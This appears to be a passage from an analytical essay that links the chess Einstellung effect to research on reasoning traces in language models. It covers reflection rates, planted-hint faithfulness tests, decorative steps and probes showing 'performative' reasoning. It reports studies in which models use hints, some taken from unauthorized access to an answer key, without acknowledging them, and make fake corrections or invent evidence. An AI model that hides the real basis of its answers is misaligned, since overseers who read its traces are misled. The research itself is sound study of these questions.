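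If the players searched in memory, their gaze might not show it, but the comparison group makes this explanation less convincing. Those players also had to find a second move in an imagined position, and their eyes did turn to the squares of the mate in three. Their eyes turned there only shortly before they answered, though, when they may already have found the move. Gaze may follow a promising idea more closely than ideas the player considers and drops. The recordings are therefore evidence against a search that left no trace in gaze, but some of the search could still have taken place in memory.

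Brevity explains more than it might seem to. Experts who saw only the one-solution problem took an average of 37 seconds to find the mate in three. As a rough model, suppose that a player with no distracting plan is equally likely to find it in any given second. The chance of finding it within eight seconds is then:

1 − e^(−8/37) ≈ 0.194

Even if the smothered mate did not bias their search, all 11 Candidate Masters in the think-aloud experiment would miss the three-move mate about 9% of the time (0.806¹¹ ≈ 0.09). Nobody finds a three-move mate instantly, so the true chance of finding it within eight seconds is probably lower, and the short search time would then explain even more of the failures. On the other hand, some of the 37 seconds must have been spent discovering that the smothered mate did not work, which players with the original position did not need to do. The familiar plan could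 therefore have caused most of the failures just by giving players a reason to stop searching. However, the short search time does not explain the gaze pattern unless much of the recording came from before the search began.

Bilalić and colleagues favour the explanation that the familiar plan kept drawing the players' attention back. This explanation fits the gaze averages, and other research makes it plausible that the players would not notice. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, studied a task in which an irrelevant object suddenly appears and people often look at it by mistake. In their first experiment, people reported only about a quarter of these errors. An object that suddenly appears is a much cruder distraction than a chess pattern, but the result shows that something can pull people's eyes away from where they mean to look without their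 knowing it.

The same gaze averages fit a player who kept to the familiar plan, hoping to make it faster. The smothered mate takes five moves, and White sacrifices the queen on g8 only on the fourth. A player might naturally try the sacrifice on the second move instead. If the rook captures, the knight mates on f7 and White has won in three moves. But the knight is still on g5 and does not guard g8, so the king can take the queen. To see this, a player has to consider g5, f7 and g8, the three squares that Bilalić and colleagues used to measure interest in the familiar solution. Such a player would be searching for a shorter win, as they reported, but the measure would suggest they were stuck on the familiar one.

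This explanation also fits Saariluoma's view that a recognized pattern sets the goal of the search. It fits the short search times too, because a player would soon run out of ways to rearrange the smothered mate. There is no direct evidence for it, since the published accounts do not list the moves that players considered. The newspaper anecdote about Saariluoma's other position counts against it, because players there mentioned different first moves.

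The player's attention may have been biased, the search may have been brief, or the player may have been trying to shorten the familiar plan. These could easily occur together. A player might try to rearrange the smothered mate, glance elsewhere for a few seconds, drift back and stop. Under any of these explanations, the player told the truth about what they were trying to do.

### An experiment that could separate them

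In a better experiment, once a player first named the smothered mate, a tone would sound at unpredictable intervals of perhaps five to ten seconds. At each tone, the player would name the move they were considering. They would be reporting something in short-term memory, which people can usually do, and the researchers could compare each answer with the player's gaze just before it.

A player who names new moves while looking at the squares involved in the familiar smothered mate is probably searching in memory or using peripheral vision. One who suggests an early queen sacrifice on g8 is trying to shorten that mate. If players name new moves at first but keep returning to the familiar sequence, biased attention becomes a more likely explanation. The strongest reason to doubt that players were searching would be that they could name only the moves of the smothered mate and had no idea for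 improving it.

The players should also have to keep looking for a better move for two minutes after finding the smothered mate. Under the rough model above, about 96% of undistracted players would find the mate in three in that time (1 − e^(−120/37) ≈ 0.96). If most Candidate Masters then found it, their earlier searches were probably too short. If most still missed it, something other than a short search must have caused them to miss it.

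To rule out peripheral vision, researchers could show only the pieces near the point where the player is looking. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) used a similar display in which players searched six miniature boards for one with a double check. The pieces were visible only on the board they were looking at, so experts could not examine neighbouring boards in advance from the corner of the eye. In the smothered-mate position, such a display would force players to look toward b2 at least once to learn that a bishop was there. They could still remember the bishop afterward, though, and the display would help little with h6, which is empty. A small window might also make the smothered mate harder to recognize, and the experiment depends on players seeing it quickly. The prompts and the two-minute search would therefore be more useful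 than the restricted display.

Prompts could change the search they are meant to measure. When Marti and colleagues' participants knew they would have to report their eye movements, they took 145 milliseconds longer per trial and looked more often at letters of the target's colour. A chess player who has to name a move every few seconds might likewise stick more closely to the stated aim and try more new moves. A second group could search for the same two minutes without prompts, to test whether prompts help players find the mate.

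## What happens to a model's answer when it writes that it is checking

A reasoning trace already contains much of what those prompts are meant to collect. A chess player who says "I am looking for something shorter" may never name a move, but a model that writes "wait" or "let me try another way" usually then writes more working and another answer. Researchers can list the answers in a trace in order and see whether the answer changed after the checking. To find out whether the written steps produced the answer, they need to alter the trace or measure the model's internal activations.

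### Counting the answers in a trace

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted answers in this way for eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers numbered the lines of each trace and gave them, with the problem, to a second language model, which listed every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from one. If a problem asks for the last three digits of N, for example, the line "N = 123456" counts as the answer 456. The second model did not have to solve the problem or judge the answer. People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%.

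Kang and colleagues divide the text after a model's first answer into pieces of reflection, each ending with another answer. They call a piece confirmatory if it keeps a right answer or repeats the same wrong one, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Over 90% of the pieces were confirmatory, and mostly under 2% were corrective. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

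This resembles the chess result, but a model that confirms a correct answer isn't stuck. Chess experts who kept the smothered mate failed because the task was to find the shortest win. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a model that has reached it should keep it. Only returning to the same wrong answer looks like being stuck, and the 90% figure includes both those returns and successful checks.

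### How often reflection corrects a wrong first answer

The share of reflections that correct an answer does not measure how well a model catches its mistakes. For example, one model might get 95 of 100 problems right at the first attempt and correct all five errors, while another gets 50 right and corrects only five of its 50 errors. If each model reflects once per problem and neither changes a right answer to a wrong one, 5% of reflections are corrective for both models.

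The useful figure is therefore the share of wrong first answers that end up right. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, relates it to accuracy as follows:

F = I + (1 − I)R − I·D

I is the share of first answers that are right, and F is the share of final answers that are right. R is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and D is the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues report I and F for each model and benchmark. R is at least (F − I)/(1 − I), the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that are wrong. R is higher than this if the model also changed right answers to wrong ones, because those changes reduce the gain. The table applies this formula to the averages over their eight models.

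| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected, net of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

On Math500, reflection seems to have corrected at least two in five of the wrong first answers, while on AIME 2024, a hard competition, it corrected almost none. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because first answers on AMC were nearly as accurate as on Math500, yet the net correction rate was only 5%.

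The form of the answers may explain some of the difference. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas Math500 and Olympiad Bench answers also include fractions, formulas and sets. If an unfinished formula is extracted as a first answer, the finished one will look like a correction. About 6% of the extracted answers were faulty, and only 9% of first answers on Math500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes could inflate the rate considerably.

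In a more direct test, Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognize when Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, had written an answer, and then stopped its reasoning there. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Errors therefore rose by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. On Math500 they more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too soon, since on AIME 2024 the interrupted model scored 77.9%, below the 81.7% accuracy of its first answers when it ran freely. Even so, the Math500 result suggests that some of the reflection there was useful.

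Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a worse result in *FoE*, which compared the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones on AIME 2025 and a set of difficult science questions. They report that, excluding problems where both were right, later solutions corrected the first in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases, or 1% to 8% of the cases where the first was wrong. In every comparison, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

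That last finding is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' data, in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after its first answer. Jiang and colleagues tested the same model on the same competition but compared whole solutions instead of single answers, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both groups report that models rarely recover from a wrong first answer on hard problems.

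Models from 2026 vary widely in how often they correct a wrong first answer. In *AhaPro*, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99, not counting one change between two nearly identical phrases, and its net gain was zero. The models did not all start with the same errors, so the rates are not a strict ranking. On 68 puzzles that both Qwen models first got wrong, one corrected four and the other ten.

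In most of these measurements, models kept most of their wrong first answers after reflection. This alone does not show an Einstellung effect, since a model may keep a wrong answer only because it cannot find the right one. In chess, the one-solution problem ruled out that explanation, but the studies of mathematical reflection have no counterpart to it.

### What models learn from traces full of checking

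Reflection changes few answers, yet models improve when they learn from traces that contain a lot of it. To test what the extra reflection teaches, Kang and colleagues selected traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They made six shortened versions of each trace, ending after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then wrote a final answer from each shortened trace. This produced six training sets with the same number of tokens but different amounts of reflection.

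The researchers trained two smaller models on each set. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 percentage points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces contain several ways to solve the same problem, which helps a model get new problems right at the first attempt.

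These training traces repeated a correct answer many times, so they offered little practice in correcting mistakes. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training examples that contained a genuine correction, from none to all. This made no clear difference, and the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, gave a similar result. In two further models, it improved first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

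### Checking a result and looking for another

Much of what models write during reflection describes checking a result they already have, not searching for a different one. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "recheck", which verifies an earlier result, for instance by repeating a calculation, from a "rethink", which changes the strategy or tries another approach. They had GPT-5 label the reflective steps in traces on four mathematics benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of these steps, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

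So the high rate of confirmation in that study applies to rechecks, whereas the chess players' reported search for a shorter win is closer to a rethink. Rechecking can be useful even if it rarely leads to a correction. If one recheck in ten finds an error, a long trace with dozens of them may catch several. Models reflect more on easier problems, which is a better reason to doubt that they check where it is needed. Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflective steps on Math500, where errors are rarest, and Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers there than on AIME.

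A recheck can also test the wrong thing. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace on a counting problem. Three mathematics books and five English books go on a shelf, and each subject has to stay together. In the trace, the model allows the mathematics block to start in six places, calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4320, and writes that this is correct. The multiplication is right, but the English books stay together only if the mathematics block is at one end of the shelf. That leaves two places instead of six, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1440. Similarly, a chess player can confirm again that the knight can reach f7 without testing the assumption that matters.

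Liu and colleagues found that models often show some uncertainty about whether to reflect when they begin such self-affirming passages. When they blocked the word "wait" wherever the model gave it a low probability, five models produced traces that were 8% to 19% shorter, with about the same accuracy. Models can therefore skip many announcements of a check with little effect on how often they are right.

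In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether excessive checking comes from a quick guess that the model never writes down. To reveal the guess, they made the model skip its reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. DeepSeek-R1's majority guess was right on only 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. Traces in the half with the larger gap were 21% to 43% longer, across three models and three of the tasks. In finer comparisons, models took about equally long to reach a first answer whatever the gap, so the extra length came mostly from reflection and probably not from harder problems.

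They also removed the question from the model's input as soon as it had written an answer. On AIME 2024, traces from one model had averaged 10,796 tokens, with the first answer at 5,023. Without the question they averaged 7,706, so the part after the first answer shrank by more than half:

(10,796 − 7,706) / (10,796 − 5,023) ≈ 0.54

Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem in 30. Dang and colleagues conclude that rereading the question revives the guess, which then conflicts with the reasoned answer and prompts more checking. Alternatively, a model without the question may have less to check its answer against. A further experiment supports their view, though. A model reflected more when they trained it to hold wrong guesses and less when they trained it to hold right ones.

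Unlike the smothered mate, a first impression of this kind usually gives way to the reasoned answer, but it keeps the model checking that answer. A model may therefore write "let me double-check" because its answer conflicts with a guess that appears nowhere in the text. A reader could easily mistake the phrase for a sign that the model has spotted a weak step.

### Returning to the same mistake

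Reflection resembles the chess result more closely when a model repeats a mistake it has promised to avoid. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models an open-ended task, which was to invent or find four questions for a psychological test without copying any from the existing tests. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

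When a question failed, the models were asked to explain why, write themselves some advice and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, so the models repaired about 27% of their failures (0.21/0.77). Among the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. This is weaker evidence that the models were stuck than it may seem, because a few kinds of failure were very common. If each failed attempt had drawn its kind of failure at random from the observed mix, 75% would still have matched. The excess is about 11 percentage points. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

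In one example, the advice had little effect. OpenAI's o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads that spread across a lake and wrote that it was not part of the tests, although it is one of their standard questions. After being told that the item had failed, the model defended the same choice and submitted it again. Its text mentioned the rule against copying before and after this feedback, so the trace would have reassured a reader who looked only for signs that the model had considered the rule.

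Jiang and colleagues describe a similar gap in mathematical traces. They inserted remarks telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error, then sorted its responses. During the first solution, 67% of responses were true corrections. During later solutions, 64% were "fake corrections", in which the model changed its wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31% left the error in place.

Prompted reviews give similar results. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, asked five models without built-in reasoning to review their own answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and improved 233. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had simply repeated it 56% of the time. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognized flawed reasoning as flawed 44% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17% of the time when the reasoning was its own. *RiddleBench*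 attributes this gap to a bias toward confirming its own work. But QwQ-32B's own mistakes come from problems it found hard, while some of the other model's mistakes may come from problems QwQ-32B could solve. A fair comparison would use flawed reasoning from both models about the same problems.

The closest parallel to the chess players is in *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. It finds that in open-weight models, whose full traces are available, a wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, forms in the first steps and lasts to the end. The models sometimes reason their way to the correct solution and support it with an observation, but they usually return to their first belief, and they also tend to invent evidence for it.

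A model that writes out the right solution and then returns to its first belief cannot have missed the solution for lack of knowledge. This is better evidence of an Einstellung effect than a wrong answer that survives a recheck. The model resembles the opening specialists in chess, who mentioned the right plan and dismissed it, more than the players who never found the mate in three. However, the analysis is meant to explain failures. A model that found the right solution and adopted it would often have succeeded, so a sample of failures makes returning to the first belief look more common than it is.

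### Familiar problems with one decisive change

Other researchers take a familiar kind of problem and change it so that the usual solution no longer fits. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions this way, explicitly invoking the Einstellung effect. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. This normally suggests bleeding in the brain, and the usual next step is a CT scan of the head. But the patient in this question has no brain, so bleeding there is impossible, and the right choice is to gather more information.

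Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models available in December 2024 scored between 48% and 52%. At least two of the three physicians who reviewed each question judged that it needed only knowledge a medical graduate should have. The researchers did not pair each question with an unaltered version, so they could not show directly that the familiar pattern caused a particular error. More than half of the questions also offered the option of seeking more information, and a model that generally prefers to act would do badly on those whether or not the familiar pattern misled it.

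Newer models have caught up with the physicians on these questions. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, found that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75% and that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ reliably from the physicians' 66%. Of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude consistently answered 11 correctly. The human average is imprecise because it comes from only five physicians, and the questions are public, so they may have been in some models' training data. The improvement is still large enough to show that the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of language models.

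Subtler changes remained difficult. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which accuracy fell, sometimes by more than half, when researchers altered familiar answer patterns. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases. In both versions of one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden chest pain, trouble breathing and a family history of collapsed lung. Only his own medical history differs. In the first version he has had a collapsed lung, and in the second he has had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung.

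Chen and colleagues measured how often a model that diagnosed the first version correctly gave the same diagnosis for the second, where that diagnosis was wrong. We can also calculate how often the model adapted correctly by dividing their share of pairs with both versions right by their share with the first version right.

| Model | First version right | Of these: kept the old diagnosis | Of these: changed to the right one |
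|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% |

These rates are high, but the design reverses the logic of the chess experiment. Solving the first version shows that a model knows the familiar diagnosis, but not that it would recognize the other disease in a typical patient. The researchers also chose cases in which the two diagnoses had been almost equally likely, and the models got only about half of the unaltered ones right, so some of the errors may come from weak medical knowledge. In the example, a third version without the misleading family history would help to separate weak knowledge from fixation on the familiar diagnosis.

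The written reasoning gives some evidence of whether the models noticed the change. In just over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the key evidence never appeared in its reasoning. In about 43% the reasoning mentioned the evidence but did too little with it, and in 22% it explained the evidence away. GPT-5 did the sorting itself, and human experts agreed well with it on a sample. (Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the cases that mentioned the evidence, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.)

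In most of its errors, then, GPT-5 had at least written down the new fact. Kim and colleagues found a similar case with DeepSeek-R1, on a question about a patient whose amputated limbs made the usual way of measuring blood pressure impossible. The model kept the routine advice to measure again by falsely claiming that a cuff would work on the forehead. If a model writes down the decisive fact and then argues around it, we can rule out a simple failure to notice. A trace that omits the fact is harder to interpret, because a fact can influence an answer without appearing in the trace.

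## Whether the written steps produce the model's answer

Researchers can look for such hidden influences by planting one. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint.

### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they put cues in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

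In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, it was acknowledged in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so even a long trace may leave out something that affected the answer.

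Young extended the test to 12 models from nine families, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. That happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29%.

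Young then classified the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a trace's reasoning depended on the hint, not just whether the trace mentioned it. By this standard, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The second method counted any trace containing a telltale phrase as acknowledging the hint and sent only the rest to a panel of three judge models, which raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

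| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most on traces that involve the professor's view. A trace that mentions this view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search but could fail the judge's review. The chess players who missed the shorter win would have had a similarly mixed result. They readily named the smothered mate, but if Bilalić and colleagues are right, they did not know it was holding their attention.

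DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader standard, and that the model itself may have changed. The rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the definition of disclosure. It also depends on whether the hint helps. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

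A hint test can prove that a trace left out something that affected the answer, but it reveals little about whether the written steps affected it too. A hint might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. A trace that included the arguments but not the hint would be incomplete, but its steps would still have helped produce the answer. Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint's content, because any added text can change a borderline answer, and some of those changes will match the hinted option by chance.

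### Changing one step at a time

Researchers can test whether a written step affects the answer by altering the step and seeing what happens to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a measure, the True Thinking Score, in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* and later applied it to newer models.

They cut a trace off just after the step they want to test, add the words "The final result is", and record how likely the model is to give the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they shift the numbers in the step by small random amounts and measure again. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step s is the average size of the two differences:

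TTS(s) = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is how much the step changes the answer's probability when the earlier steps are intact, which indicates whether the model needs the step. S is how much the step changes that probability when the earlier steps contain errors, which indicates whether the step can lead to the answer without their support.

As an invented example, suppose a trace calculates 12 × 15 = 180 and later repeats the multiplication as a check. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives its original answer with probability 0.99, or 0.97 if the researchers alter the check to read 183. With errors in the earlier steps, the probability is 0.60 when the check is correct and 0.10 when it is altered. Then:

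TTS = ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26

The model barely needed this check because its earlier work was right, but the check could have corrected the answer if that work had been wrong. Now suppose the check has almost no effect on the answer, so the two differences are only 0.003 and 0.001. The score is then 0.002, and Zhao and colleagues would call the step "decorative", even though its wording could be identical to that of the first check.

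On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by deleting steps from finished traces and asking the model for its answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the reduction is one-third.)

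These results support the claim that many steps are unnecessary once the trace is complete, but they do not show that the model could have written the remaining steps without them. The score can also miss a step's effect on later steps, because it measures the model's answer immediately after a step. For example, a decision to use coordinates might leave that answer unchanged but make a later calculation possible. Such a decision may also contain no numbers to alter, so the score suits calculations better than changes of plan.

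In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's internal activations instead of its text. They computed the average difference between the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations of a step the model had not been using. This could make the model use the step, and in some cases a previously unused self-check then corrected an earlier error. Whether a check affects the answer therefore depends partly on an internal state that a reader of the trace cannot see.

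### Steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which steps in a trace matter. To measure a step's importance without changing any text, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached its original final answer. If 26 of the 50 continuations started just before a step reached that answer, and 47 of the 50 started just after it did, the step raised the probability from 52% to 94%.

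In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and should check again. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and it found a wrong sign there. Both passages sound like a careful solver looking for a mistake, but only the step about point A affected the answer.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With Qwen3-1.7B's extended reasoning mode off, under 2% of its steps on the main test set were consequential. The researchers then asked other language models to identify those steps from the text. To set a ceiling that allowed for sampling error, they calculated how well half of the continuations predicted the results from the other half. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth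 of this ceiling.

Training helped judges much more on traces that ended in a wrong answer. They reached about half of the ceiling on those traces, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right answer. The first result may overstate the judges' ability, because Qwen3-1.7B often introduced a wrong answer in the last step, where it is easy to find. A step that leads to a correct solution seems much harder to recognize.

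Some self-checks appear to affect the model's answer. When Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly without extended reasoning, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the steps that most often affected the answer. The model wrote few of them, so the estimates are rough. With extended reasoning on, steps that affected the answer were rarer, and calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the most likely to do so.

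Du and colleagues also applied their method to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint suggesting an answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Even a trace that mentioned the hint could consist entirely of steps that left the model's probable answer unchanged.

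A step can also score zero under this method and still be necessary. Suppose a model always calculates 17 × 24 = 408 correctly before answering. If it continues from just before that line, it will write the line again, so the chance of the right answer is the same before and after the line. But if a researcher changed 408 to 418, the answer might well be wrong. Zhao and colleagues' method would detect that the answer depends on the calculation, but Du and colleagues' method would not.

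For the same reason, a high chance of success at the start does not mean that the model already has the answer. Without extended reasoning, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces were likely to end correctly from the first step onward. Extended reasoning raised that share to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began, but the model may instead have been reliable at solving them in writing. To tell which, researchers need to know what answer the model would give before writing any working.

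### Reading the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. They tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways at successive points in each trace.

The first method used a probe trained on the activations from partial traces to predict the final choice among A, B, C and D. A probe that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance, so this one learned how much weight to give each token in the trace so far. The second method, forced answering, stopped the model and made it choose immediately. In the third, a text monitor (another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the same partial trace and reported which answer the model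 had reached, or that it had not reached one yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice accurately from the beginning, well before the monitor could. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as though it were working out an answer that is already available internally. They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference between the probe's rate and the monitor's.

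| Model | Difference in slope, recall questions | Difference in slope, science problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These figures are differences in how fast accuracy rose over a trace, not in accuracy itself. If the probe's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 45% to 97%, the slopes would be 0.10 and 0.52, and the difference would be 0.42. A value near zero means the two improved at about the same pace, though the probe could still have been ahead by a constant amount. GPT-OSS also had a sizeable difference on the science problems, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1.

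The probe's accuracy early in the trace depends on the model's size as well as the question. In a family of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate early on. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Smaller models may need the written steps to reach answers that larger models can recall.

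When a probe finds the answer early, the later text may still be a useful check. Some evidence comes from Boppana and colleagues, who stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy on both sets of questions, while saving 68% of the tokens on the recall questions (at a 95% confidence threshold) and half on the science problems (at an 80% threshold). Most of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, even on hard problems, but the small loss of accuracy suggests some of it mattered.

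The monitor's late start shows that the text leaves out how strongly the model already favours an answer, but not that anything in the text is false. An accurate trace of a model working through four options may not name a winner until the end, and the monitor is correct to classify it as undecided until then.

### When backtracking is genuine

Boppana and colleagues also found evidence that reconsideration in a trace can reflect a real change in the model's internal answer. They had Gemini label backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's traces on the recall questions. If these turning points were only a learned style, they should be about as common when the model's internal answer stayed steady as when it shifted.

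Turning points were less common in the 215 of 522 traces where the probe gave the final answer at least 90% confidence from beginning to end. They made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. The difference held for each kind of turning point, including backtracking, which was rare in both groups (0.1% against 0.3%). Boppana and colleagues infer that turning points usually express genuine uncertainty.

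In one trace, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. After considering the options, it favoured an answer that was correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about how Python 3 differed, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed. On a question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start. It did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

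The paper's abstract states that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The rates support a weaker claim. If the steady traces and the others were equally long, the steady ones would contain about a quarter of all the turning points:

(215 × 0.020) / (215 × 0.020 + 307 × 0.045) ≈ 0.24

Steady traces may well be shorter, which would lower that share. But the comparison group also includes traces in which the probe's confidence started below 90% and rose without any change of answer.

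The timing is even less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on the recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on the science problems. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the jumps instead, which would fit the idea that its written doubts help to change its answer. The results also varied with the number of steps the researchers counted and the size of jump they required. Backtracking is therefore a reasonable sign that a response involved some uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the answer changed.

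### Through the trace or around it

The methods so far all bear on whether the information that determines an answer passes through the written trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make this their definition of faithfulness. A prompt P can influence an answer A by way of the trace C, or the model can use the prompt directly when it answers. In a faithful trace, the influence takes the first route:

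P → C → A

They break this down into three requirements.

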